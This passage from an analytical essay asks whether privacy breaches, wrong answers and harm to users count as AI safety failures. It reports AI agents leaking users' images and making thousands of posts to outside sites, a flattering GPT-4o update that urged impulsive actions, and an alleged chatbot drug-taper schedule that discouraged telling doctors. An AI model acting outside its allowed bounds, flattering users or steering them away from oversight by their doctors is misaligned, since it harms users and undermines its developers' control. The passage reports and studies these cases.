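Her neighbours and the postman already know the address, so what matters is who else receives it, as Nissenbaum's theory would predict. Averages can also mislead here, because most leaked addresses hurt nobody and a developer who measured injuries per leak would find a tiny number. Since the system usually can't tell which residents are in hiding, a cautious developer would treat every home address as if it might be hers. OpenAI says it trains its models to decline requests for certain private information about people even when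 that information is already public, which is sensible for this reason.

Suppose a man's conversation with a chatbot about his depression appears on a public website under his name. If his employer reads it and finds an excuse to dismiss him, he loses his income. If his family reads it, he may feel ashamed or relieved, and if nobody reads it, he may never know about the leak. The leak is a safety failure on the broad definition because it puts his job and reputation at risk, but it is one in the engineering sense only if it also puts his health or property at serious risk.

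The leak could also injure people in a less obvious way, by discouraging those who hear about it from asking chatbots about their symptoms. Some of them may not ask a doctor either. Citron and Solove count this kind of self-censorship as a harm to autonomy, but it also harms health if it delays treatment. This effect would be hard to measure and easy to exaggerate, so it is a stronger reason to include the medical chat in a safety assessment than to accept any particular estimate of the damage.

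Advertising is the weakest example of a safety failure among these cases. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, notes that OpenAI's June 2026 privacy policy describes using information from advertisers and other partners to personalise ads for people on its Free and Go plans, who can change this in their settings. Suppose a user sees ads for running shoes because a shop has passed on what she bought. She may reasonably object that she never expected a chatbot to use her shopping history, and she might have a complaint on either account of privacy, but it would be odd to call the chatbot dangerous.

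Profiles can become dangerous when they reveal or exploit something about a person. Advertisements for prams could reveal a teenager's pregnancy to her parents, and advertisements for betting could lead a recovering gambler to lose his savings. In both examples the safety problem is the harm to the person, which a profile could cause without breaking any privacy rule.

### The 53 images

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had sent material from its training and testing systems to outside websites, which was both a privacy breach and a failure of alignment. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026), the company had identified 53 instances of agents posting users' images to image-hosting sites, under links that the sites didn't list publicly. OpenAI had persuaded the hosts to remove most of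 them and was still working on the rest. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* points out that 53 instances might mean 53 images or 53 users with several images each.

The leaked images came from accounts whose settings allowed OpenAI to train on their data. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*, writes that OpenAI removes account details before training and then filters out names, contact details and account numbers. The leaks happened before the safeguards OpenAI added after the Hugging Face break-in.

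How much harm the images did is unknown. OpenAI declined to tell Reuters when the agents had posted them or whether they showed real people, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*. Three people familiar with the company's practices warned that personal details can survive anonymisation. A photograph may show a face or a letter, for example. But an unlisted link to a picture with no name attached is much less dangerous than the address of the woman in hiding, and no account of the case describes anyone being harmed.

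It was a breach of privacy on either account. The users had allowed OpenAI to train on their images, or at least had not refused, but that permission didn't cover publishing them. OpenAI's comment, "This is not an appropriate use of this data", is close to Nissenbaum's view, since the complaint is about where the images went and not about OpenAI having them.

It was also an alignment failure, because the agents did something their developer didn't intend. Mills reports that OpenAI was investigating the images as part of a wider review of agents acting outside their intended behaviour. There was no outside attacker, so the intent-based definition of AI safety would treat the case as an accident and include it too.

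However, a privacy officer and an alignment researcher would count different incidents as failures. LB.ua's *ШІ-агенти OpenAI опублікували в інтернеті зображення користувачів із ChatGPT* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most of the data its agents sent out did not come from users. To the alignment researcher, an agent that posts a maths problem without permission has failed in the same way as one that posts a family photograph. The privacy officer would be concerned only about the photograph, and equally concerned if a careless employee had posted it.

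They would also suggest different fixes. The alignment researcher would want to train the agents differently and monitor them more closely. The privacy officer would ask why agents with any internet access could also access users' photographs. Denying the agents access to the photographs would have protected the users whatever the agents did, but the agents would have been just as likely to publish anything else they could access.

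OpenAI told dozens of organisations that its agents might have affected their websites, but said it couldn't tell the users whose images had leaked, because its anonymising methods and privacy policy prevented it from "reassociating" the images with their accounts. That separation protects users, since a thief who copied the training data would have trouble connecting a picture to a name. It also means someone whose photograph is still online can't ask the host to take it down, because they don't know it is there.

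What a company calls an event can affect whether the public hears of it. In early September OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites, including a disused German wiki where they made about 17,000 posts. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the company promised a framework within weeks for reporting misaligned behaviour. People whose photographs leak would probably want to know, whether the company calls the leak a privacy, security or misalignment problem.

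### Reading conversations to catch misuse

Privacy and safety conflict directly when a company looks for people who misuse its models, because it has to examine their conversations. Examining one request at a time misses a lot of misuse. A criminal can split an attack on a corporate network into twenty questions that each look like ordinary research, or send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. Detecting these patterns requires looking at many requests together, so the requests have to be stored, at least temporarily.

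Many businesses had contracts for "zero data retention", under which an AI company doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing them. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* ended zero retention for Anthropic's most capable models from 9 June 2026. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for 30 days by default on every platform that offers these models. The change affected only organisations that had zero retention, since Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations.

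By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, an approved reviewer may read it, and each access is recorded in a log that reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

OpenAI responded in August with a trial of what it calls Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that automated systems look for patterns across a customer's related requests, while the content stays on the customer's own computers. In another version, still in development at the time, OpenAI stores the content but the customer holds the encryption keys. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. Customers who appeal can choose to show OpenAI the conversation. OpenAI still keeps images that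 its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report such material.

Anthropic moved towards the same design in September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found retention difficult. The new scheme will let them keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and have their own staff review alerts. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models, but not the more restricted Mythos models, with zero retention for their internal work. *Covered Models* still gave a default retention period of 30 days after the release of Fable 5.2 in November.

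| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic's September scheme | OpenAI's trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content stays | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | Customer's own cloud, if the customer chooses | Customer's systems, or OpenAI's under the customer's keys |
| Who can read a flagged conversation | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Customer's staff | Customer's staff |
| What the AI company's staff learn | The content, if they review it | No need to see the content | Category and severity of the alert |

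The newer designs show that some of the conflict came from engineering choices. Detecting a pattern requires storing and analysing data, but the AI company's employees don't always have to read it. Anthropic's temporary exemption also suggests that the company could tolerate a gap in its monitoring of customers it trusted, since its filters still checked each request as it arrived. Neither company's announcement gives a figure for how much misuse the longer-term monitoring catches, so it is hard to judge how much privacy is worth giving up for it.

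Some of the conflict remains. Sending alerts to the customer works well against a rogue employee or a thief with stolen passwords, but less well if the customer's own managers are planning the crime. OpenAI's staff receive a signal and can act on it, but they can't read the conversation to check whether the alert is a mistake. A wrongly flagged customer may have to give up its privacy to show that it did nothing wrong.

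Stored conversations can help to catch criminals, but storing them is also a risk, because other criminals may want to steal them. If a service handles a million conversations a day and keeps each for 30 days, an intruder can steal about 30 million of them. If it keeps them for five years, the intruder can steal about 1.8 billion. According to Scripps News, Anthropic keeps new consumer chats for five years if users let it train on them, and for 30 days if they don't.

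### Privacy inside or outside the definition

In a 2025 statement, Altman treats privacy as separate from safety. For adults, automated systems monitor for serious misuse, and the gravest cases, such as a threat to someone's life, may go to a human reviewer. For teenagers, Altman writes, "We prioritize safety ahead of privacy and freedom". OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages from how they use ChatGPT and, in some places, to ask for identification. He calls this a privacy compromise for adults but a worthwhile one. If a user under 18 was thinking about suicide, the company would try to contact the user's parents, or the authorities if it couldn't reach the parents and the danger was imminent.

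This wording is useful because it names what people give up. An adult who has to show a passport to use a chatbot can see that OpenAI has taken some privacy to protect children, and can argue about whether that tradeoff is fair.

But ranking privacy below safety can hide a danger. Suppose a fifteen-year-old tells ChatGPT that she wants to die because her father beats her, and the company contacts her father. Staff who treat her secret as a privacy matter may rank it below her safety, although her safety depends partly on keeping it from him. A human counsellor would ask who is at home before calling. If the staff counted exposure as a possible safety harm, they would have to compare two risks to the girl, and might look for another adult to call.

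Putting privacy entirely inside safety creates the opposite problem. Suppose employees read every conversation on a service, told nobody and occasionally prevented a murder. A calculation of harm would favour this, since the reading itself would count as no harm, as it did with the landlord who read the diary. Most people would still object for reasons other than the risk of injury, just as they would object to police searching every house in a city even if the officers damaged nothing and found a few weapons.

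The trade-offs are therefore clearest when a safety assessment includes the injuries and losses that exposure can cause, while the right to privacy remains a separate limit on what a company may do to prevent harm. The fifteen-year-old's father is then one of the dangers assessed, and having employees read everything exceeds the limit even if it gets good results.

Keeping the right separate also makes it easier to ask whose privacy a policy protects. Under the new monitoring schemes, a bank can hold the keys to its own logs, but the customers whose accounts appear in them cannot, and may not know the logs exist. OpenAI's trial also excludes the consumer versions of ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. A bank's payroll queries may therefore get stronger protection than the personal things a teenager tells ChatGPT.

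## Whether unreliable answers and harm to users are safety failures

A chatbot can harm its user without a privacy or security breach, for example by giving a wrong answer or by agreeing too readily with someone who is losing touch with reality. By late 2026, American courts had dozens of lawsuits over such harms, most of them against OpenAI. Engineers distinguish unreliable systems from unsafe ones, and knowing why helps in deciding whether these harms are safety failures.

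### Reliable but unsafe, safe but unreliable

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define reliability as "continuity of correct service" and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A failure is minor if its harm is about equal to the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic if the harm is vastly greater, so a catastrophe need not threaten extinction. If a chatbot gives the wrong year for a battle, the failure is minor because the user loses roughly what the right year was worth to her. A wrong dose for a heart drug can be catastrophic because it may kill her, while the right answer would only have saved her a phone call.

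Reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety because, as Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), safety is a property of a whole system and not of its parts. Suppose a hospital has a program that reads chest scans but gives no answer when it is unsure, which happens 40% of the time. The program is unreliable, but a radiologist reads the remaining scans herself, so the missing answers don't endanger patients. Suppose also that a company designs a companion chatbot to keep lonely people talking for as long as possible. The chatbot reliably does this every night, but it may still harm a user who stops sleeping and seeing friends.

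Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when the specification describes the system's function badly. This doesn't make the companion unreliable, because they define the function as what the system is intended to do, and this company intended long conversations.

Reliability and safety often go together in practice. In *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?*, an engineer with more than 30 years in the reliability field accepts Leveson's point but still sees an indirect correlation. That seems right for chatbots too, since one that invents fewer drug doses will usually cause fewer poisonings, as long as people keep using it the same way.

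### When a wrong answer becomes dangerous

A wrong answer becomes a safety matter when someone relies on it, the possible loss is serious, and nobody catches the mistake in time. Suppose people ask a chatbot a million questions about medicines a day. (These figures are invented.) It gets 1% wrong, people act on a tenth of the wrong answers, a twentieth of those are dangerous, and pharmacists or doctors catch nine in ten of the dangerous ones. The number of people seriously harmed each day is then:

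1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 5

If the company halves the error rate and nothing else changes, the number of people hurt falls to 2.5. But users may notice that the chatbot is usually right and trust it more. If they now act on 30% of the wrong answers, the number rises to 7.5, which is higher than before the improvement. If they also consult pharmacists less, and so discover only half of the dangerous mistakes, it rises to 37.5.

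Avižienis and colleagues say that a system should be dependable enough for how much people depend on it. People depend on chatbots a good deal for health advice. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026) cites a January report from OpenAI that 40 million users a day ask ChatGPT about healthcare.

A suit filed on 27 October 2026 alleges a case in which all three conditions held. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with severe epilepsy, worried that her medication was affecting her speech in job interviews. According to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*, her parents allege that ChatGPT wrote a schedule that took her from her full dose to nothing in about 25 days, and that it sometimes encouraged her not to tell her doctors. She died about two days after her last dose. Her neurologist told The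 New York Times that he would not have considered reducing the drug, given her history. If the allegations are right, the chatbot gave her bad advice and also helped to keep it from the doctors who would probably have caught it.

OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said that the model, GPT-4o, is no longer available and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. No court has ruled on the claims. The parents' lawyers argue that OpenAI could have built a firm barrier, because its published rules for model behaviour already include such barriers. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that users can't override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, while the guidance on regulated medical advice has lower authority. A ban on schedules for stopping a prescribed drug would be much easier to defend than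 a ban on all advice about prescriptions, which would also stop a user from learning that two of her pills are dangerous together.

Bad advice can also keep people from seeing a doctor. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate answers led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs.

### A trial of medical advice

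Lawsuits don't show how often advice goes wrong. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study of 1,298 people in Britain. Participants read descriptions of medical situations, drawn from a set of ten, and said what the condition might be and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

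| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group. The chatbot users often left out symptoms, and the replies mixed good suggestions with bad ones. In an extreme case, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar words and got opposite advice. A company that tested only its model would have found an error rate of about 5% in naming conditions, but its customers would have failed about two times in three. This is good evidence for Leveson's claim that safety is a property of the whole system.

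The study doesn't show that the chatbots made anyone less safe than a search engine would have. The participants were acting out a story and weren't in pain, and choosing the wrong level of care could mean an unnecessary trip to hospital as well as a missed emergency. The models date from 2024, and newer ones probably ask better questions. But the gap came largely from how people and models communicate, so higher scores on medical exams alone wouldn't show that it has closed.

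### The flattering update

A chatbot can also harm users by telling them what they want to hear. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and three days later the company began to withdraw it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the model had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and that this behaviour raised safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

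OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which seems to have weakened the training that limited flattery. The usual pre-launch tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update.

OpenAI said its safety review would treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was testers' impressions and not a measurement. It also planned to test for sycophancy and to let some users try new versions early. The safety review would therefore cover unreliability and sycophancy, although the harm from either is usually far below the "severe harm" described in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

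### What the figures on distressed users mean

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

Neither figure shows that ChatGPT caused anyone's condition. A large share of the people who call a crisis line are thinking about suicide, but they were in distress before they called. People in distress may also turn to a chatbot because it is free and available at any hour. To find an effect, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots, or follow the same people over time.

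The figures are also uncertain because the conditions are rare. If an automated detector wrongly flagged just 0.05% of users who have no sign of psychosis or mania, those errors would account for about 400,000 of the 560,000 people counted each week. OpenAI acknowledged that such conversations are hard to detect and measure. The detector may also miss people who hide their symptoms, so the true number could be higher.

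The estimates do matter for foreseeability. A company that believes a million people a week talk to its product about suicide has to design for them, whether or not the product contributed to their distress.

### Simulated patients and real ones

In *EmoAgent*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) report that simulated patients' mental state deteriorated in more than 34.4% of conversations with popular chatbot characters. GPT-4o played the patients, who had depression, delusions or psychosis, using profiles based on ones that clinical psychologists had curated. It talked to four characters on Character.AI, a platform for chatting with fictional characters, including a possessive demon and a domineering chief executive. Before and after the conversations, GPT-4o filled in psychiatric questionnaires in the patient's role.

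The 34.4% matches the result for depression in one of the two chat styles tested. Each of the four characters had eight conversations with each of three simulated patients, making 96 in total, so about 33 ended with a worse score. Another program steered the conversations towards sensitive subjects to test whether the characters would break their rules. The depression questionnaire covers the past two weeks, which a single chat can't change, so the second score reflects GPT-4o's prediction, based on the conversation, of how a depressed person would answer. The experiment can't show how many real users get worse, but it is useful for finding characters that respond badly to distress, and Qiu and colleagues also used it to test a monitoring system that reduced the deterioration.

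Fang and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week controlled trial with 981 participants, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned people to text or to one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with others. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to chat more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not measure the effect of using one.

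A chatbot can also help its users. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave a purpose-built therapy chatbot to about half of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders, and put the others on a waiting list. After four weeks, the depressed users' scores had improved by about six points on a 27-point scale, compared with under three for those waiting. Clinicians helped build the chatbot and staff watched the conversations for signs of danger, so the trial is weak evidence about unsupervised, all-purpose assistants. It is still evidence against treating emotional conversation with a machine as harmful in itself.

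### The lawsuits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. As Hendrix (2025) summarises in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, they claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT defectively and gave no proper warning, and that the chatbot made Adam dependent on it and encouraged his suicide. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, but did not interrupt the conversations.

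*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the parents rely partly on an old test in product law, arguing that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. That test is close to the everyday sense of "safe" that security professionals appeal to.

OpenAI denies the allegations. Kang (2025) reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* that the company blamed Adam's misuse of the platform. The passage quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* includes "unforeseeable use" among the causes. That claim is hard to accept under the ISO and IEC guide's standard of foreseeable misuse, because teenagers confide in things that answer them. OpenAI's own estimates, published six months after Adam died, make the claim even harder to accept for later cases.

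The Raine case is unresolved. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined it with 11 others in February, over the Raines' objection. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that by July there were about two dozen cases, and lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more. In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, announced three more suits that it expected to be added to the group. When KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* appeared on 1 December, the families still didn't know whether OpenAI would be held legally responsible.

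Garcia v. Character Technologies ended without a verdict. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following a long attachment to one of the platform's characters. According to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*, she testified to Congress that the platform had no means of protecting him or alerting an adult. In January 2026 the company, its founders and Google agreed to settle her case and four others. The terms are secret, and Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* noted that the agreement was "in principle" and still needed court approval. In October Character.AI declared bankruptcy. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, mentions both the lawsuits and the company's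 trouble earning revenue.

Before the settlement, the judge in Garcia's case had ruled that Character.AI could count as a product under liability law, which a presentation from George Mason University (2026) lists first among the lessons of the case. Her ruling covered defects in the app, not the ideas its characters expressed. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reports that OpenAI has argued, in suits over a mass shooting in Florida, that ChatGPT isn't a product at all. Whether ChatGPT is a product could decide who pays damages, but it has little bearing on whether ChatGPT is safe, since people also call services such as surgery and taxis safe.

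Eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, accusing it of advertising ChatGPT as safe although the product's design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states had coordinated, shared lawyers and filed long identical passages, so the suits are not eight separate judgements that something is wrong.

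### Unsafe or merely bad

The families argue that a consumer product which foreseeably injures its users is unsafe by any ordinary standard. If a heater sometimes gave off carbon monoxide, people would call it unsafe, not just poor quality. The engineering sense of safety also supports the families when the injury is a death or a psychotic episode, because it covers damage to health even when there is no explosion or attacker.

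A wrong answer is a safety failure when the user's safety depends on it. For example, a chatbot can write a schedule for stopping epilepsy drugs for one particular patient and adjust it every day as she reports new symptoms, and her safety depends on how good that schedule is. One objection is that wrong answers are only a matter of quality, since encyclopaedias contain mistakes too and readers don't call them dangerous. That is true of mistakes like the wrong date for a battle.

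Another reply is that suicide and psychosis are matters for mental-health policy, and that more clinics would save more lives than better chatbots. This may be true, but it concerns which problems to prioritize, not what counts as a safety failure. Bad brakes would be a safety defect even if better ambulances would save more lives than better brakes.

The argument from free choice is stronger. Adults may climb mountains, drink and confide in whomever they like. Many people were attached to GPT-4o, and when OpenAI removed it in August 2025, their complaints persuaded the company to bring it back for paying users. A rule that made every chatbot distant and cautious would take away something they value. But free choice justifies more risk when people know what they are choosing. A climber knows she could fall, whereas someone whose chatbot has learned to agree with her may take its agreement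 as evidence that she is right. Users who tried the flattering update seemed to like it, but their approval was poor evidence that it was good for them.

Critics of a broad definition also worry that counting mild distress as a safety failure would dilute the word "safety", a process that Fearnley and Habli describe as vertical creep. Under that standard, a model could fail by truthfully telling a writer that her novel is dull and pass by flattering her.

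### How serious, and caused by what

A severity threshold would exclude the dull novel from safety failures. Avižienis and colleagues' comparison of harm with benefit provides a reasonable threshold. The writer's disappointment is about as large as the value of honest criticism, so any failure is minor, whereas a suicide is incomparably worse than the loss of a pleasant conversation. But the threshold has to apply to what could happen to the most vulnerable foreseeable users, not to the average effect. Most people who got the flattering update received some silly compliments, but the same behaviour could be disastrous for a man who believed that his family was poisoning him.

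If severity were the only test, chatbots would still be blamed for too much, because many people who were already ill use them. So it seems fair to require that the chatbot caused the harm. But courts and engineers need different kinds of proof. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 million people use a chatbot and 10,000 of them would have a psychiatric emergency in a given year anyway. If the chatbot raises the rate by 10%, it causes 1,000 of the resulting 11,000 emergencies. With no other evidence, the chance that it caused any one patient's emergency is about 9%. A court that asks whether causation is more likely than not would therefore reject every claim, although the chatbot had injured 1,000 people.

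Chat records improve on those odds because they may show that a plan began with the chatbot, or that the user had made it months before. They can't show what would have happened without the conversation. An engineer can compare two versions of a chatbot without knowing that about each user. She can release them to similar groups, count the emergencies and choose the version with fewer, though she would need very large groups because emergencies are so rare. If calling something a safety failure required proof that the chatbot caused the harm in each case, a company would have no reason to make that comparison until it had lost in court.

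The comparison should also count the people the chatbot helps. If it causes 1,000 emergencies and prevents 1,500, withdrawing it would leave the public worse off. The people harmed would still have a safety complaint if a better design could have spared them without much harm to the others, just as drivers can complain about a defective airbag even though airbags save lives overall.

### A separate standard for children

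Free choice is a weaker defence when the user is fifteen, and companies have begun to treat children differently. Duffy (2026) reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that Character.AI said in late 2025 it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Duffy also cites a Pew Research Center survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they used chatbots daily, so a stricter standard would affect many of them.

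Such a standard would not cover most of the deaths that have reached the courts so far. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists eight suits in the first group against OpenAI. Five were over the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. A 23-year-old in a suicidal crisis is no better able to judge what a chatbot tells him than he was at 17. A company that protected only children could also come to treat adults' deaths as their own choice.

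A user's age should affect what a company allows by default more than whether a death counts as a safety failure. A company might reasonably offer romantic role-play only to adults, but it makes sense to interrupt a conversation in which someone of any age is planning suicide. Banning teenagers from chatbots completely would leave some of them with nobody to confide in, and a chatbot that directs a frightened teenager to a helpline is safer than one that refuses to talk.

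## How laws, institutes and companies draw the line

A court can decide whether a chatbot was defective without defining AI safety. A government that founds a testing institute has to be more explicit about what the term covers, as does a company that pays outsiders to report flaws, because the wording determines where staff and money go.

### The British institute

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), in the version updated in January 2024, lists the "safety-relevant properties" that the British institute would evaluate. Some are abilities that would help an attacker. Others might worsen harms to society, such as psychological effects, biased outputs and discrimination. The list also includes an AI system's own safety and security, including whether its cybersecurity is adequate, and tendencies that might lead to loss of control.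 A longer account of the institute's early priorities adds privacy harms.

That list covers most of what security professionals ask for, but only for the most advanced systems. It also has no entry for unreliability, so it doesn't clearly cover a chatbot that invents a drug dose when neither bias nor an attacker is involved.

The institute did study bias at first. The AI Safety Institute (2024) described one experiment that February in which researchers asked a language model for career advice for invented teenagers. For a teenager who liked French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent. If they were less affluent, it did so 13% of the time and usually suggested becoming a historian instead.

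The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, still lists "societal impacts" as a test area. But its examples are now the manipulation of people's beliefs, the quality of AI advice, criminal misuse and social destabilisation, and they do not include bias or privacy. Work on bias may have continued, since these are only examples, but the institute's priorities seem to have shifted some months before it was renamed.

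In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on", and that the institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. Other parts of the department would deal with bias, for example by funding technical projects on discrimination. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that it had focused on security from the start (Fortune, 2025).

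This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, or with a promise by Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the institute. LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* recalled that Sunak had said the institute would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. Kyle's "always" is accurate about chemical weapons and cyberattacks, which were priorities from early on, but misleading about what the institute dropped.

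Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change", according to Silicon Republic's *UK’s AI Safety Institute renamed to reflect new focus*. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

The Center for AI Policy objected for a different reason. It took the new name to mean that the institute would deal only with harms that have a clear perpetrator, such as fraud or a bioweapon. It compared this to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. An AI system that runs a water supply or an electricity grid could malfunction disastrously without anyone misusing it. But the group also thought that arguing about names was a waste of time. It said American politicians could copy the British name if they liked,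 provided that their own institute kept working on both misuse and technical faults.

The British institute's later plans mostly answer the objection. Kyle (2025) had already written to the chair of a parliamentary committee that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious people. In *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, the AI Security Institute then assigned a whole team to autonomous systems that might escape human control. It also planned to monitor overreliance on AI and risks to health from unreliable outputs, and to study whether advice from chatbots improves or harms users' wellbeing. The institute therefore included unreliability, which it had left off its list when it was called the Safety Institute.

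The AI Security Institute also runs a fund for outside researchers that supports work on emotional dependence, which it describes as a risk of AI companions with human-like features. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that over a third of British people had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. The institute also lists alignment as one of its research areas, although the definition based on intent places alignment under safety, not security.

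The malfunction objection still has some force. The agenda proposes to track unreliable outputs mainly by collecting data and interviewing people about how AI spreads through important sectors, whereas models are tested directly for whether they can help with cyberattacks. A hospital would learn little from either about whether a particular product gives sound advice.

Even before it was renamed the AI Security Institute, the UK's AI Safety Institute said in 2023 and again in 2024 that it did not aim to designate any system "safe". The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* criticised the whole approach because testing a general model doesn't give adequate assurance about a particular use. It called for two changes that don't depend on the institute's name: tests in context, carried out with each sector's regulators, and legal powers to replace voluntary access.

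### Three names in America

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced in June that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The renamed centre would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and look for hidden backdoors in foreign systems.

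The statement does not mention bias, privacy, harm to users or loss of control. The word "demonstrable" also makes it harder to raise concerns about new dangers. Before July 2026, for example, a sceptical official could have called a break-in by hundreds of unsupervised agents speculative.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed that the institute would continue its core mission under another name. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece that July, wrote that "language is never neutral" in governing AI, and saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness.

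The second renaming gives some support to MacKenzie's view. By October 2026 the body had become the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST's page of the same name describes the center's main task in almost the same words as the 2025 statement, with "SI systems" in place of "AI systems".

At least one project has outlasted both changes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions that might serve good or bad ends. The company Scale AI developed them with the centre under a partnership announced in February 2025, when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute. Scale tested about 30 models on the questions. The models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use.

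One would expect a chemistry test to survive, though, since every proposed definition of AI safety covers chemical weapons. The fate of work on bias is better evidence for judging Carvao's claim, and the British government openly dropped that focus. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, told Axios that he feared people would come to see AI safety as a censorship issue, which is roughly how Lutnick presented it. He also doubted that the renamings would change much, because he considered what everyone had done so far "largely ineffective anyway".

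Officials don't seem to need a common term to cooperate. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* recommitted the Canadian AI *Safety* Institute and the British AI *Security* Institute to working together. Their agreement began in 2024 as a partnership on the "Science of AI Safety".

### Separate traits, or one wide word

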